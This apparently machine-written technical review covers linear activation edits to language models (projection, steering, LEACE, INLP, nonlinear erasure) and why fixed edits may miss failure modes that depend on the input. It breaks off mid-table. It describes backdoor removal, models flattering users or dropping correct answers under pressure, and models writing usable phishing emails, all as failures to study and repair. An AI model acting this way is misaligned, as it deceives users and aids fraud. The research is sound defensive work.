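# When failure modes depend on the input: the limits of global linear edits to language models

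## How a model's behaviour is edited through its internal activations

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To pick each token, it converts the text so far into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers. The layers combine the activations using other numbers, called weights, which are learned in training and then stay the same for every input. To correct unwanted behaviour, developers usually train the model further, which changes the weights. Activation editing is an alternative that takes less computation. Researchers look for a pattern in the activations that accompanies the unwanted behaviour, then remove it or add its opposite while the model runs. Often they can build the change into the weights afterwards without more training.

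How well a single permanent edit works depends on how many internal patterns cause the failure. If a model's false statements all pass through one pattern, whatever the topic, one edit could remove most of them. But if the model invents birthdays through one mechanism and miscounts letters through another, an edit built from the birthdays won't fix the letter counts, and nobody will notice without testing them. The same applies to flattery and help with crimes.

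### Hallucination, sycophancy and harmful compliance

A language model hallucinates when it produces plausible falsehoods. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew the date. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Hallucination also covers answers that contradict the prompt, such as a wrong count of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a survey of 116 works, separates factual errors from failures to follow a source. For example, if a passage names the previous holder of an office and the question asks who holds it today, an answer that copies the name is faithful to the passage but factually wrong. In models that describe images, object hallucination means text that misreports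 which objects the picture contains.

Sycophancy is excessive agreement with the user, or flattery. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5. A sycophantic reply calls the user brilliant and agrees that the answer is 5. The researchers label these as two behaviours, sycophantic praise and sycophantic agreement. They analyse only questions that the model answers correctly under neutral wording, so that they don't mistake ignorance of arithmetic for deference.

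Harmful compliance means giving real help with a harmful request. If someone asks for an email that impersonates a bank to steal passwords, a model complies by writing a usable one, even if it puts a paragraph of fraud warnings first. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) applies this rule, and counts usable help even when the reply breaks off afterwards. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a slightly broader definition, which includes any substantive attempt to fulfil the request, however partial. It labels replies that neither refuse nor help, such as lectures, as "deflection" and counts them as safe.

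The opposite error is over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request. *Blind Refusal* (2026) gives the example of a question about popular shoplifting methods to look out for, which a shopkeeper might well ask. Anyone who edits a model to refuse more has to check that it still answers such questions.

### The residual stream

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the transformer, the design behind most language models, as a stack of layers that communicate through a running total, the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream vector. It starts as the embedding, a vector that stands for the token itself, and every layer adds to it twice. The layer's attention part brings in information from other positions; its feed-forward network, or MLP, works on one position alone. In symbols,

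h = h₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ

where h₀ is the starting vector and each Δ is the output of one component. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) draws the consequence that the stream is the only channel between components across layers and positions. If an edit deletes some information from the stream at every position, later layers have to do without it, unless one of them works it out again from what remains.

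Stream vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. A direction is a vector of length one, such as r = (0.6, 0.8). For a stream vector h = (5, 5), the dot product h·r = 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7 measures how far h extends along r. Researchers work with directions rather than single entries because the stream has no preferred axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

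Several directions span a subspace, the set of all their weighted sums. In a stream of three numbers, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span a plane. Its rank, the number of independent directions in it, is 2. Adding (0.6, 0.8, 0) as a third direction leaves the rank at 2, because that vector already lies in the plane.

### Finding a direction

The simplest way to find the direction is to take the difference in means. Researchers average the activations from examples that show the behaviour, average those from examples that do not, and subtract the second average from the first. Suppose sycophantic replies give the activations (4, 3) and (6, 1), and honest ones give (1, −1) and (3, −3). The averages are (5, 2) and (2, −2), so the difference is w = (3, 4). Dividing w by its length, 5, gives the direction r = (0.6, 0.8) from above.

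The same vector can serve as a probe, a simple classifier that detects a property from activations. Its score for an activation h is h·r, which is 4.8 and 4.4 for the sycophantic examples and −0.2 and −0.6 for the honest ones. Probes are usually evaluated by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Here both sycophantic examples score higher than both honest ones, so the AUROC is 1. If one honest example had scored 4.5, it would have scored higher than one of the sycophantic examples, so only three of the four pairs would be in the right order and the AUROC would be 0.75.

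Many probes are instead trained with logistic regression, which fits the weights that best separate the groups. On the same data, it can give a different direction from the difference in means, and Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain why in *The Geometry of Truth*. If truth varies along one direction and an unrelated feature varies along another that is not at right angles to it, logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel the interference from the unrelated feature. This helps with classification, but the probe no longer points along the direction in which truth varies. The difference in means still does, as long as the unrelated feature has the same average in both groups.

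An unrelated difference between the two sets of texts often won't average out. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) describes a sample in which the French texts are disproportionately about men. A probe trained on that sample to detect French could also detect maleness, and a difference in means computed from it would have the same fault.

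A more basic reason to distinguish probes from difference vectors is that they respond differently to a change of coordinates, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If the first coordinate in the toy example is measured in units half as large, its values double, and the difference vector changes from (3, 4) to (6, 4). To keep its scores the same, the probe must change from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.3, 0.8). The two vectors are then no longer parallel, even though the model hasn't changed.

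A high AUROC shows only that a feature can be read from the model's activations. Huang treats it as a separate and stronger claim that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour, which must be tested with an intervention and suitable controls, such as an equally large change in a random direction.

When one direction seems too few, researchers estimate a subspace. In *Nullu*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) pair each image with a true and a false description, subtract one description's activations from the other's, and stack the differences into a matrix. They then use a singular value decomposition to rank directions by how much of the differences each accounts for, and keep the top few. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) take a difference in means, remove it from the individual differences, and add the three leading directions of what is left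 to form a rank-4 subspace. However, a direction that accounts for a lot of variation may not drive the behaviour, and different examples can produce a different subspace.

### Deleting and adding a direction

Projection, also called ablation, deletes the part of an activation that lies along r:

h′ = h − (h·r)r

For h = (5, 5), the part to delete is 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6), which leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with r is zero. For a subspace, the formula becomes h′ = h − QQᵀh, where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses this operation in a stream of 5,120 numbers. Deleting k directions leaves the other 5,120 − k unchanged, so a low-rank projection is a small operation geometrically, regardless of how much it changes behaviour.

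Steering adds a multiple of the direction instead:

h′ = h + αr

A positive α should strengthen the behaviour and a negative one weaken it. Steering and projection give the same result for some activations and different results for others. With α = −7, both move (5, 5) to the same point. But the activation (−1, 2) extends only 1 unit along r, so projection subtracts 1 and leaves a component of 0, while steering subtracts 7 and leaves −6.

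The units can be confusing because many researchers steer with the raw difference vector w rather than with r, so α = 4 in the toy example means a shift of 20 units instead of 4. Yao and colleagues find both conventions in the well-known study that reported a single direction for refusal. Its researchers added the raw vector to activations, but scaled it to length one before projecting it out. The raw vector's length therefore affects the addition but not the deletion. Both operations are legitimate, but they test different claims about "the direction".

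Projection and steering can both be written as h′ = Ah + b, with a fixed matrix A and a fixed vector b. An operation of this form is a global linear edit if it acts on every input. Conditional edits are not global linear edits, because the current input determines whether or how strongly they act.

### Moving the edit into the weights

Running an extra operation at every layer and every token is a nuisance, and people who share a model's weights may want the edit to travel with them. Projection allows this because it is linear: projecting a sum gives the same result as projecting each term and then adding. Since the stream is a sum, one can project each component's contribution before it goes in. A component adds Wz to the stream, where W is its output matrix and z its internal activation. The projected contribution is

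(I − rrᵀ)Wz

where I is the identity matrix and rrᵀ is the matrix that extracts the part of a vector along r. Replacing W with (I − rrᵀ)W once does the work of projecting the output every time. The name for this is weight orthogonalisation.

The equivalence is exact only if the edit covers everything that writes to the stream. Suppose (5, 5) is the sum of an embedding (1, 2), an attention output (3, 1) and an MLP output (1, 2), which extend 2.2, 2.6 and 2.2 units along r. Editing all three removes the full 7 units along r, while editing only the MLP leaves 4.8. Bias terms (constants that some layers add) must be edited too, and there must be no nonlinear step between the output matrix and the stream.

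Published edits are often narrower than this. Kim and colleagues, for example, try to remove backdoors, which are behaviours set off by a hidden trigger in the input. They edit the attention and MLP output matrices of layers 12 to 34 and estimate a separate direction for each layer. They recompute the activations after editing each layer, because a change in an early layer alters the input to every later one.

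The projection can also be built into a matrix W that reads the activation, because multiplying a projected activation by W gives the same result as multiplying the original by W(I − rrᵀ). Yang and colleagues describe their edit this way, saying that the new weights act as if the incoming features had already been projected, with no extra computation when the model runs. Editing one reading matrix stops only that matrix from using the direction, and other layers can still use it.

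Steering is easier to make permanent because the vector αr is constant, so adding it to a layer's bias has the same effect as adding it to the stream at each token. *SPECTRUM* (2026) gives the general rule that any fixed matrix following a linear module can be absorbed into the module's weights and bias. The rule is mathematically exact, but rounding can make the two versions differ slightly in practice.

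### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis made such edits plausible. It holds that a network represents features of its input as directions, so an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, with each weight giving the strength of one feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) put the hypothesis into its current form. Park and colleagues observe that if it were true, linear algebra would be enough to interpret and control a model's behaviour.

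Park and colleagues identify at least three claims within the linear representation hypothesis: that a concept occupies a subspace, that a linear probe can measure it, and that adding a vector can change it without changing other concepts. They prove that the three fit together under a suitable choice of geometry. However, the proof applies only to a model's last layer, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, and most edits act on earlier layers.

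Even when features have directions, those directions may not be perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues use "superposition" to mean packing more features into a space than it has dimensions, which forces some of them to overlap. Deleting one feature's direction then also removes part of any feature that overlaps with it. In the toy example, removing r changes a harmless feature along (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48), which is a fifth shorter.

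Lee and colleagues also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples, so the case for editing rests on the weak one, from which we can infer little about any particular failure. Evidence for one feature in one model does not carry over to another feature or model. Studies can also use the same name for different things. Lee and colleagues point out that one study of "gender" compares nouns such as king and queen, while another looks at gender bias in sentences about nurses. "Hallucination" and "sycophancy" can likewise each cover different things, so a direction estimated from invented birthdays may have nothing to do with a miscounted letter.

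## What a fixed linear edit can and cannot remove

### Four hypotheses about a failure

The simplest hypothesis is that the model's activations shift along the same direction r whenever it is about to fail, whatever the topic. The difference in means computed from cases where the model invents birthdays would then be nearly parallel to the one from cases where it miscounts letters, and deleting either direction would reduce both failures.

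A looser hypothesis is that difference vectors from different topics aren't parallel but all lie in one low-dimensional subspace. For example, birthdays might shift activations along r₁, and letter counts along a mix of r₁ and r₂. Deleting one direction would then help some topics more than others, but deleting the whole subspace should help on every topic, even those not used to estimate it.

The hypothesis of context-specific subspaces is that each kind of input has its own small subspace, with little overlap between them, so an edit built from prompts about birthdays does almost nothing for prompts about letter counts. Some work on image-describing models starts from this idea and estimates a separate hallucination subspace for each cluster of inputs. The hypothesis is hard to distinguish from a shared subspace of higher rank, because researchers can always combine the subspaces they have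 found into one larger subspace. They can test between the two by adding new contexts. The rank of a shared subspace soon stops growing, whereas context-specific subspaces add new directions with every context, and the edit that removes them all does more and more damage.

In *Multi-Adapter Representation Interventions via Energy Calibration* (2026), researchers computed a correction vector from a model's activations for each question it answered wrongly. The vectors varied substantially in both length and direction, which counts against one shared direction. This doesn't rule out a shared subspace, because many different vectors can lie in the same plane.

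The remaining hypothesis is a nonlinear code, in which the failure depends on a combination of features, such as whether two of them have the same sign. A linear probe might then do no better than guessing, while a small neural network could detect the failure easily. A failure could also mix these forms, with one component common to all contexts and others specific to some.

Projection applies the same matrix, I − rrᵀ, to every input. It can look more adaptive than it is because it removes a different amount from each input, but that amount depends only on h·r. If a legal question and a medical question have the same h·r, projection removes the same amount from both.

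A failure can nevertheless depend on context and still sit in a small fixed subspace. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, models a conditional computation as

F(x) = F₀(x) + α₁(x)v₁ + … + αₖ(x)vₖ

where the directions v are fixed and only the coefficients α change with the input x. Deleting the span of the v's removes the whole conditional part, however intricate the α's are. Khemais adds that deleting one term from the sum differs from projecting out its direction, because projection also removes part of any surviving term that overlaps with it.

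### Iterative nullspace projection

Much of the theory of linear edits comes from concept erasure, which tries to remove an attribute such as gender from text representations so that, for example, a hiring model can't use it. Researchers in this field usually measure success by whether a classifier can still recover the attribute. This test doesn't measure whether a language model changes its behaviour, but it gives exact results about what remains after a projection.

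Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in *Null It Out*. They train a linear classifier to predict the attribute, then delete the direction it uses. This projects every input vector onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors it scores as zero. Other directions may still carry some of the attribute, so the researchers train a new classifier on the projected vectors, delete its direction, and repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label. The successive directions are perpendicular, and the projections combine into a single fixed matrix.

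"Null It Out" tested this kind of edit on GloVe, a set of vectors for individual words, using the 7,500 most male-associated words, the 7,500 most female-associated and 7,500 neutral ones. Before the edit, a linear classifier told male from female words perfectly. Each round of the edit trained a new linear classifier and removed the direction it relied on. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy was 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

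Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender spans dozens to hundreds of directions. If that were typical, a small edit would remove little. However, in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that one projection along the difference in means protected about as well against linear classifiers as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the rest of the space less.

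INLP needs more rounds because a trained classifier's direction is usually not the difference in means. Suppose the difference is (3, 4) and the first classifier uses (0, 1). Deleting (0, 1) leaves a difference of (3, 0), which the next classifier can use. The number of rounds is therefore a poor measure of how many directions a concept occupies.

### LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved exactly when a linear classifier has nothing left to use. Let X be the representation and Z the label. No linear predictor of Z from X beats the best constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when

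Cov(X, Z) = 0

that is, when every coordinate of X has zero covariance with the label. A convex loss is an error measure of the kind that logistic regression minimises. When the condition holds, X is linearly guarded.

Zero covariance is equivalent to every class having the same average activation, so the proof uses these averages. For a linear predictor under a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average activation. If all classes share the same average, the predictor gives the same output at every class average, so it can do no better than a constant predictor. Conversely, if the averages differ, logistic regression can improve on the best constant predictor by adding a small weight along the difference.

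A fixed edit h′ = Ph + b therefore guards the label exactly when P sends the covariance between representation and label to zero. P only has to delete the difference in means for a label with two values, and at most k − 1 directions for a label with k values.

Many edits meet this condition, including the useless one that sets every activation to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least on average. It has three steps after subtracting the mean:

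1. Whiten the activations: rescale them so that they vary equally in every direction.
2. Find the part that lies in the directions that covary with the label.
3. Undo the rescaling on that part and subtract it from the original activation.

For a label with two values, difference in means δ, overall mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the steps reduce to

h′ = h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

LEACE moves h along the difference in means, δ, as ordinary projection does, but uses a different vector, Σ⁻¹δ, to determine how far. Suppose δ = (1, 1) and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 1. If an activation differs from the mean by (2, 0), deleting its component along δ subtracts (1, 1), while LEACE subtracts only (0.4, 0.4). LEACE gives the first coordinate less weight because it varies a lot for reasons unrelated to the label.

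LEACE can remove far fewer dimensions than INLP. Belrose and colleagues used both methods to erase 18 part-of-speech tags from the activations of BERT, an early language model. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one.

A small edit can still do a lot of damage if it removes information the model needs. Belrose and colleagues also erased part of speech at every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, refitting LEACE after each layer's edit. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Deleting random subspaces of the same rank left the error at 0.69, so the damage came from losing grammatical information, not from the number of dimensions removed.

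### Rare modes survive an edit to the mean

An edit can satisfy the LEACE theorem and still leave part of a failure almost unchanged. Suppose a failure has three modes (distinct internal forms), which make up 80%, 15% and 5% of cases. Each mode shifts the activation by one unit along its own direction, and the three directions are perpendicular. When there is no failure, the activation does not shift.

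The average failure and the difference in means are then both (0.80, 0.15, 0.05). Dividing this vector by its length, √0.665 ≈ 0.815, gives r ≈ (0.981, 0.184, 0.061). Projecting out r leaves a fraction 1 − rᵢ² of mode i's signal along its own direction.

| Share of failures | Component of r | Signal left after projection |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.981 | 4% |
| 15% | 0.184 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.061 | 99.6% |

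If a failure occurs whenever more than half of its signal survives, the edit prevents 80% of failures but none in the two rarer modes. It would still look successful on a benchmark with the same mix of cases.

By the theorem, this edit is a perfect linear erasure because failures and non-failures now have the same average. The averages match because the projection moves the common mode to (0.04, −0.18, −0.06), slightly away from the rarer modes, and these many small shifts cancel the few large ones in the other direction.

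A linear score can have an AUROC other than 0.5 even when failures and non-failures have equal averages, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. In this example, scoring activations by the negative of the second coordinate puts the 80% mode at 0.18, the 5% mode at 0.01 and non-failures at 0. This ranks 85% of failures above non-failures, giving an AUROC of 0.85, although logistic regression fitted to the same data would predict a constant.

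Deleting all three directions removes all three failure modes, along with anything else the model stores in those directions. But researchers first have to know that the rare modes exist and collect enough examples of them. A random sample of 200 failures would contain about ten from the rarest mode.

Ravfogel and colleagues warned in 2020 that a dataset of biographies can be guarded for gender overall while gender remains recoverable from the nurses' biographies. They therefore proposed a stratified version of INLP, in which each round trains its classifier on biographies from one randomly chosen profession.

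He and colleagues proved that erasing a label overall and erasing it within each group can conflict. Applied to failures, the argument is short. Suppose an edit has hidden the failure within each of two topics, so that failures and non-failures on topic 0 share an average m₀, and those on topic 1 share an average m₁. If a fraction π of failures concern topic 1, the average failure is

m₀ + π(m₁ − m₀)

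The average non-failure has the same form, with its own fraction π′. If failures are more common on one topic, π and π′ differ, and the two overall averages can match only if m₁ = m₀, in which case linear classifiers can no longer tell the topics apart. An edit must therefore either leave the failure linearly readable somewhere or remove the information that linear classifiers use to identify the topic.

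In tests on four image models and 85 pairs of facial attributes, LEACE left the erased attribute readable within groups in all four models. An alternative, Task-Conditional LEACE, equalises averages within each group rather than overall. It is still one fixed projection, although fitting it requires group labels. On chest X-rays, it recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with LEACE, and its leakage within groups stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's. These results are for image representations, but the same algebra applies to language models. For repairs, erasure within each topic is arguably the better target, since a user asks about one topic at a time.

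### A label that the averages don't reveal

Suppose the data are four equally common points, (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the label is the product of the coordinates, which is +1 when the signs match and −1 when they differ. Both classes average (0, 0), so the coordinates have zero covariance with the label and LEACE changes nothing. INLP stops in its first round because training a linear classifier yields no useful direction to remove. A small neural network can still predict the label perfectly.

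A linear edit can still remove the label. Deleting the first coordinate sends one point from each class to (0, 1) and one from each class to (0, −1), so no classifier can then recover the label. Deleting the second coordinate works equally well. But deleting the diagonal direction (1, −1)/√2 leaves the label readable from the distance to the origin. Points with matching signs stay at a distance of √2, while the others move to the origin.

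A projection may be enough to remove a failure even when the model encodes it nonlinearly. LEACE and INLP fail here because they use only linear traces of the label to find the right subspace, and there are none. The right projection also removes everything else that the deleted coordinate encoded.

This matters in practice because the layers after an edit are nonlinear, and a language model has dozens of them after an early edit. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows that even when a log-linear classifier (logistic regression or its multi-class version) cannot recover a concept directly, the concept can still leak through a log-linear classifier trained for another task. However, repairing a behaviour requires removing only the information the model uses, which may be less than a neural network can recover.

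### Nonlinear erasure and its cost

One way to catch nonlinear traces is to give each input extra features, such as the products of its coordinates, and do linear erasure in the enlarged space. In the four-point example, the product equals the label, so the difference in means reveals it. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues did this in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) using kernels, which are functions that compare inputs as if they had such features without listing them all. They then trained a network to map the result back to the original space.

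The protection was narrow. Before erasure, classifiers recovered gender from GloVe vectors with over 99% accuracy. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a classifier using the same kernel averaged 59%, but one using a polynomial kernel with different settings reached 98%. A network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel the erasure used. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains that linear erasure in an enlarged space blocks only classifiers that are linear in that space.

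*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) returns to a fixed projection, but its method, LEOPARD, looks for one that makes the whole distribution of activations, not just the average, the same in every class. Deleting a coordinate does this exactly in the four-point example. LEOPARD is still a global linear edit, so it tests how well such an edit can work against nonlinear classifiers.

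Akbari and colleagues make the edit itself nonlinear. Their method, Obliviator, trains a series of networks that gradually reduce a measure of statistical dependence between the representation and the concept. They found that the best earlier methods left nonlinear classifiers 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, while Obliviator brought them close to chance.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an autoencoder. Its encoder converts the activation to a code, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from the code and the concept label. Because the decoder receives the label, the code doesn't need to carry the concept, and a penalty on dependence between the code and the concept discourages it from doing so.

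All these groups ran tests on BERT representations of short biographies, aiming to erase gender while keeping the person's profession, one of 28. Every row of the table except LEACE's uses nonlinear classifiers to measure how much gender information remains.

| Edit | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (Saillenfest and Lemberger) | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE (Belrose and colleagues) | chance, linear classifiers only | 77.3%, from 79.3% |
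| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept (Saillenfest and Lemberger) | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept (Saillenfest and Lemberger) | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels (Simai and colleagues) | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels (Simai and colleagues) | about 56% | about 61% |
| Conditional autoencoder (Simai and colleagues) | about 56% | about 74% |

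Chance accuracy for gender is about 54% to 56%. The LEOPARD figures are averages over five runs that differed by less than a point. BERT's representation has 768 dimensions, so the LEOPARD edit that kept 150 deleted 618. A fixed linear edit can therefore prevent nonlinear classifiers from recovering gender, but here the edit was far from low-rank and lowered profession accuracy by 14.5 points. The autoencoder preserved much more of that accuracy at a similar level of erasure, which means that much of the loss under earlier methods was avoidable.

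How much accuracy is lost to erasure also depends on the model and the data. Akbari and colleagues found only a mild loss of profession accuracy on representations from the newer DeepSeek-LLM-7B when Obliviator had the profession labels. In a separate test with tweets, erasing the author's dialect reduced accuracy more as they strengthened the association between dialect and sentiment in the sample. The same could happen if researchers take most of their hallucinations from one topic and most of their correct answers from another.

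An edit that completely removes a concept A must lose some information about the original representation X. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that the edit can keep at most H(X|A), the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. The proof assumes finitely many possible representations and no overlap between the groups, and the four-point example meets both conditions. Identifying one of four equally common points takes 2 bits and the label accounts for 1, so an edit can keep at most 1. Deleting a coordinate keeps exactly 1 bit, so no nonlinear edit could keep more information than the projection in this example.

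It is less clear whether any method can guarantee complete erasure in practice. Simai and colleagues prove that their method succeeds if the decoder rebuilds activations perfectly and the code is independent of the concept, but training may achieve neither. They also assume that the concept is independent of everything else worth keeping, which is rarely true of gender and profession. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that hiding a concept from every nonlinear classifier while preserving other information is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could contain the concept in encrypted form.

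Most of these experiments edit stored representations, but Simai and colleagues also edited Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, while it was generating text. They used their autoencoder to shift the model's last-layer representations from toxic to non-toxic, which lowered the average toxicity score from 0.163 to 0.074. Adding a fixed steering vector instead lowered it to 0.076, but the text was slightly less fluent and slightly less on topic. The nonlinear edit therefore had only a small advantage over the fixed linear one on this behaviour.

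### A feature to delete in one context and keep in another

Erasure removes a feature from every input, but a repair may need to remove it from only some. For instance, agreement with the user is a fault only when the user is wrong. Let v be 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and let c be 1 in contexts where the feature should be removed and 0 elsewhere. The edited feature should be v(1 − c).

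| v | c | Target v(1 − c) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the activation carries v and c along separate directions, no fixed affine edit can satisfy all four rows of the table. The feature's new value under such an edit is av + bc + d, with the same a, b and d for every input. The first row requires d = 0, the second a = 1, and the third b = 0. The edit then leaves v unchanged, so it gives 1 in the last row, where the target is 0.

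If the four combinations are equally common, the best fit by squared error is 0.25 + 0.5v − 0.5c, which misses every target by 0.25. It keeps three quarters of the feature when it should keep all, and a quarter when it should keep none.

The proof requires all four combinations of v and c to occur. If the context c = 1 never occurs without the feature, the third row drops out and v − c matches the other three targets. A linear edit can also work if the model has already computed "feature present in this context" and stored it along a separate direction. The residual stream then contains the product vc, and subtracting vc from v is linear.

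Later layers can also correct the error left by a fixed edit. With v − c, the only wrong value is the −1 in the third row. If the next layer treats negative values as zero, as layers in many neural networks do, the feature has the right effect in all four cases. So the model may still behave correctly even though no fixed linear edit gives the right activation in every case. A conditional edit doesn't need later layers to correct its output, because it deletes the feature only when c is 1. However, it needs a reliable way to read c from the input.

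## How to test whether a behaviour depends on one shared subspace

Researchers can read a direction, add it or delete it, and each operation gives different evidence about where a failure is located. A subspace is sufficient for a behaviour if adding its content produces the behaviour, and necessary if deleting it stops the behaviour. The table orders five tests by how strongly passing each one supports making a single permanent edit.

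| Test | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| A probe detects the behaviour | The activations carry a linear trace of it in that context | There is no linear trace of usable strength at that layer and token |
| The probe works in other contexts | The contexts have some readable signal in common | The probe relied on something local, though a shared signal may also exist |
| Adding the direction induces the behaviour | The direction is sufficient at that strength | The direction is not enough alone, at that layer and strength |
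| Removing the direction stops the behaviour | The model needed it on the tested inputs | The model never used it, or has another route |
| Removing it works in every context without wider damage | One shared subspace is enough for a repair | Some modes lie elsewhere, or useful abilities share the subspace |

A direction can fail one test and pass a later one. For example, if a behaviour needs two features at once, adding only one doesn't produce the behaviour, but deleting either one stops it.

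### Reading the behaviour

A probe can appear to work when it has only memorised its data. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, asked two small models trivia questions and then challenged their correct answers. They looked for a direction separating cases where the model switched to a wrong answer from cases where it kept the correct one. In a pilot with 52 replies to 13 questions, the difference in means reached an AUROC of 0.81 on Qwen2.5-1.5B. But each activation had 1,536 entries, about 30 times the number of replies, and a difference in means with that many entries can separate almost any labelling of the replies used to compute it. When they scored each question's replies with a direction computed from the other questions, the AUROC fell to 0.53. With more data, the best held-out scores were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama-3.2-1B.

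To check that the method could find a direction at all, they used it to detect whether the prompt contained a challenge, and it scored 1.000 in both models. They also shuffled the labels within each question for a baseline. With the real labels, Llama scored no better than this baseline and Qwen barely better. These results are evidence against a strong single direction at the last token before the reply, but they don't rule out a nonlinear code, a larger subspace or a signal elsewhere in the model.

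A probe that works on new questions may still detect something the model doesn't use. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares two probes fitted to different versions of the same activations. The probes were equally accurate, but pushing activations along one probe's direction had half the effect of pushing them along the other's.

A probe may also detect the prompt's wording. In a follow-up paper, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) examined attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, 57% of the heads in the first layer scored above their shuffled-label thresholds. These heads have barely begun to process the text, so they can't encode the model's coming decision. The compared replies followed different kinds of challenge, which probably explains part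 of the separation. Testing a probe in another context doesn't fix this if the same cue appears there.

Poor transfer is also hard to interpret. Suppose that failures about birthdays shift activations by (1, 3) and failures about letter counts shift them by (1, 0). A difference-in-means probe trained on birthdays puts three times as much weight on the second coordinate as on the first. On letter counts, random variation in the second coordinate could hide the shared shift in the first.

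### Adding the direction

Steering a model successfully with one feature doesn't show that the behaviour depends on that feature, because the model may have other ways to produce it. If either of two features can trigger flattery, adding one produces flattery, but deleting it leaves the flattery triggered by the other.

The added vector may also be far larger than the differences that arise naturally in the model's activations. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, gave models examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, with the answers shuffled. They then added a vector to restore the right answer. For comparison, they copied in activations from an unshuffled prompt at the chosen layer and every later one. The vector achieved 54% of that effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but it was 77 and 26 times as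 long as the typical natural difference between the two prompts' activations. Scaled down to the natural length, it achieved less than 2% in both models. The researchers had chosen one task and layer per model where steering worked well, so the result doesn't show how often effective steering involves such unnaturally large vectors.

In Qwen, three other vectors of the same length, including one built for a different task, worked at least as well as the intended one, but in Llama none worked nearly as well. Comparing the intended vector only with no edit would not reveal this difference.

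Shih and colleagues also give an example of an edit that the model uses naturally. They trained a model to write out the state of a puzzle after every move, then changed one hidden part of that state with a rank-16 edit. The model computed the next state from the edited value in 80% of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random subspaces of the same rank. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed accordingly, so the edit had not forced a particular answer.

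The result also depends on how the behaviour is defined. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, a strong push along the refusal direction made every reply to 30 questions the model had answered wrongly open like a refusal, but a judge counted only 30% of the replies as actual refusals.

### Removing the direction

In their follow-up, Aamir and Bin Adil tested eight models, having decided in advance that a usable direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70. Only the three models with at least 7 billion parameters met this threshold. They then deleted the direction at every layer in two of those models and in one that had failed. The flip rate is the share of correct answers that the model replaced with wrong ones when challenged.

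| Model | Probe AUROC | Flip rate before | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
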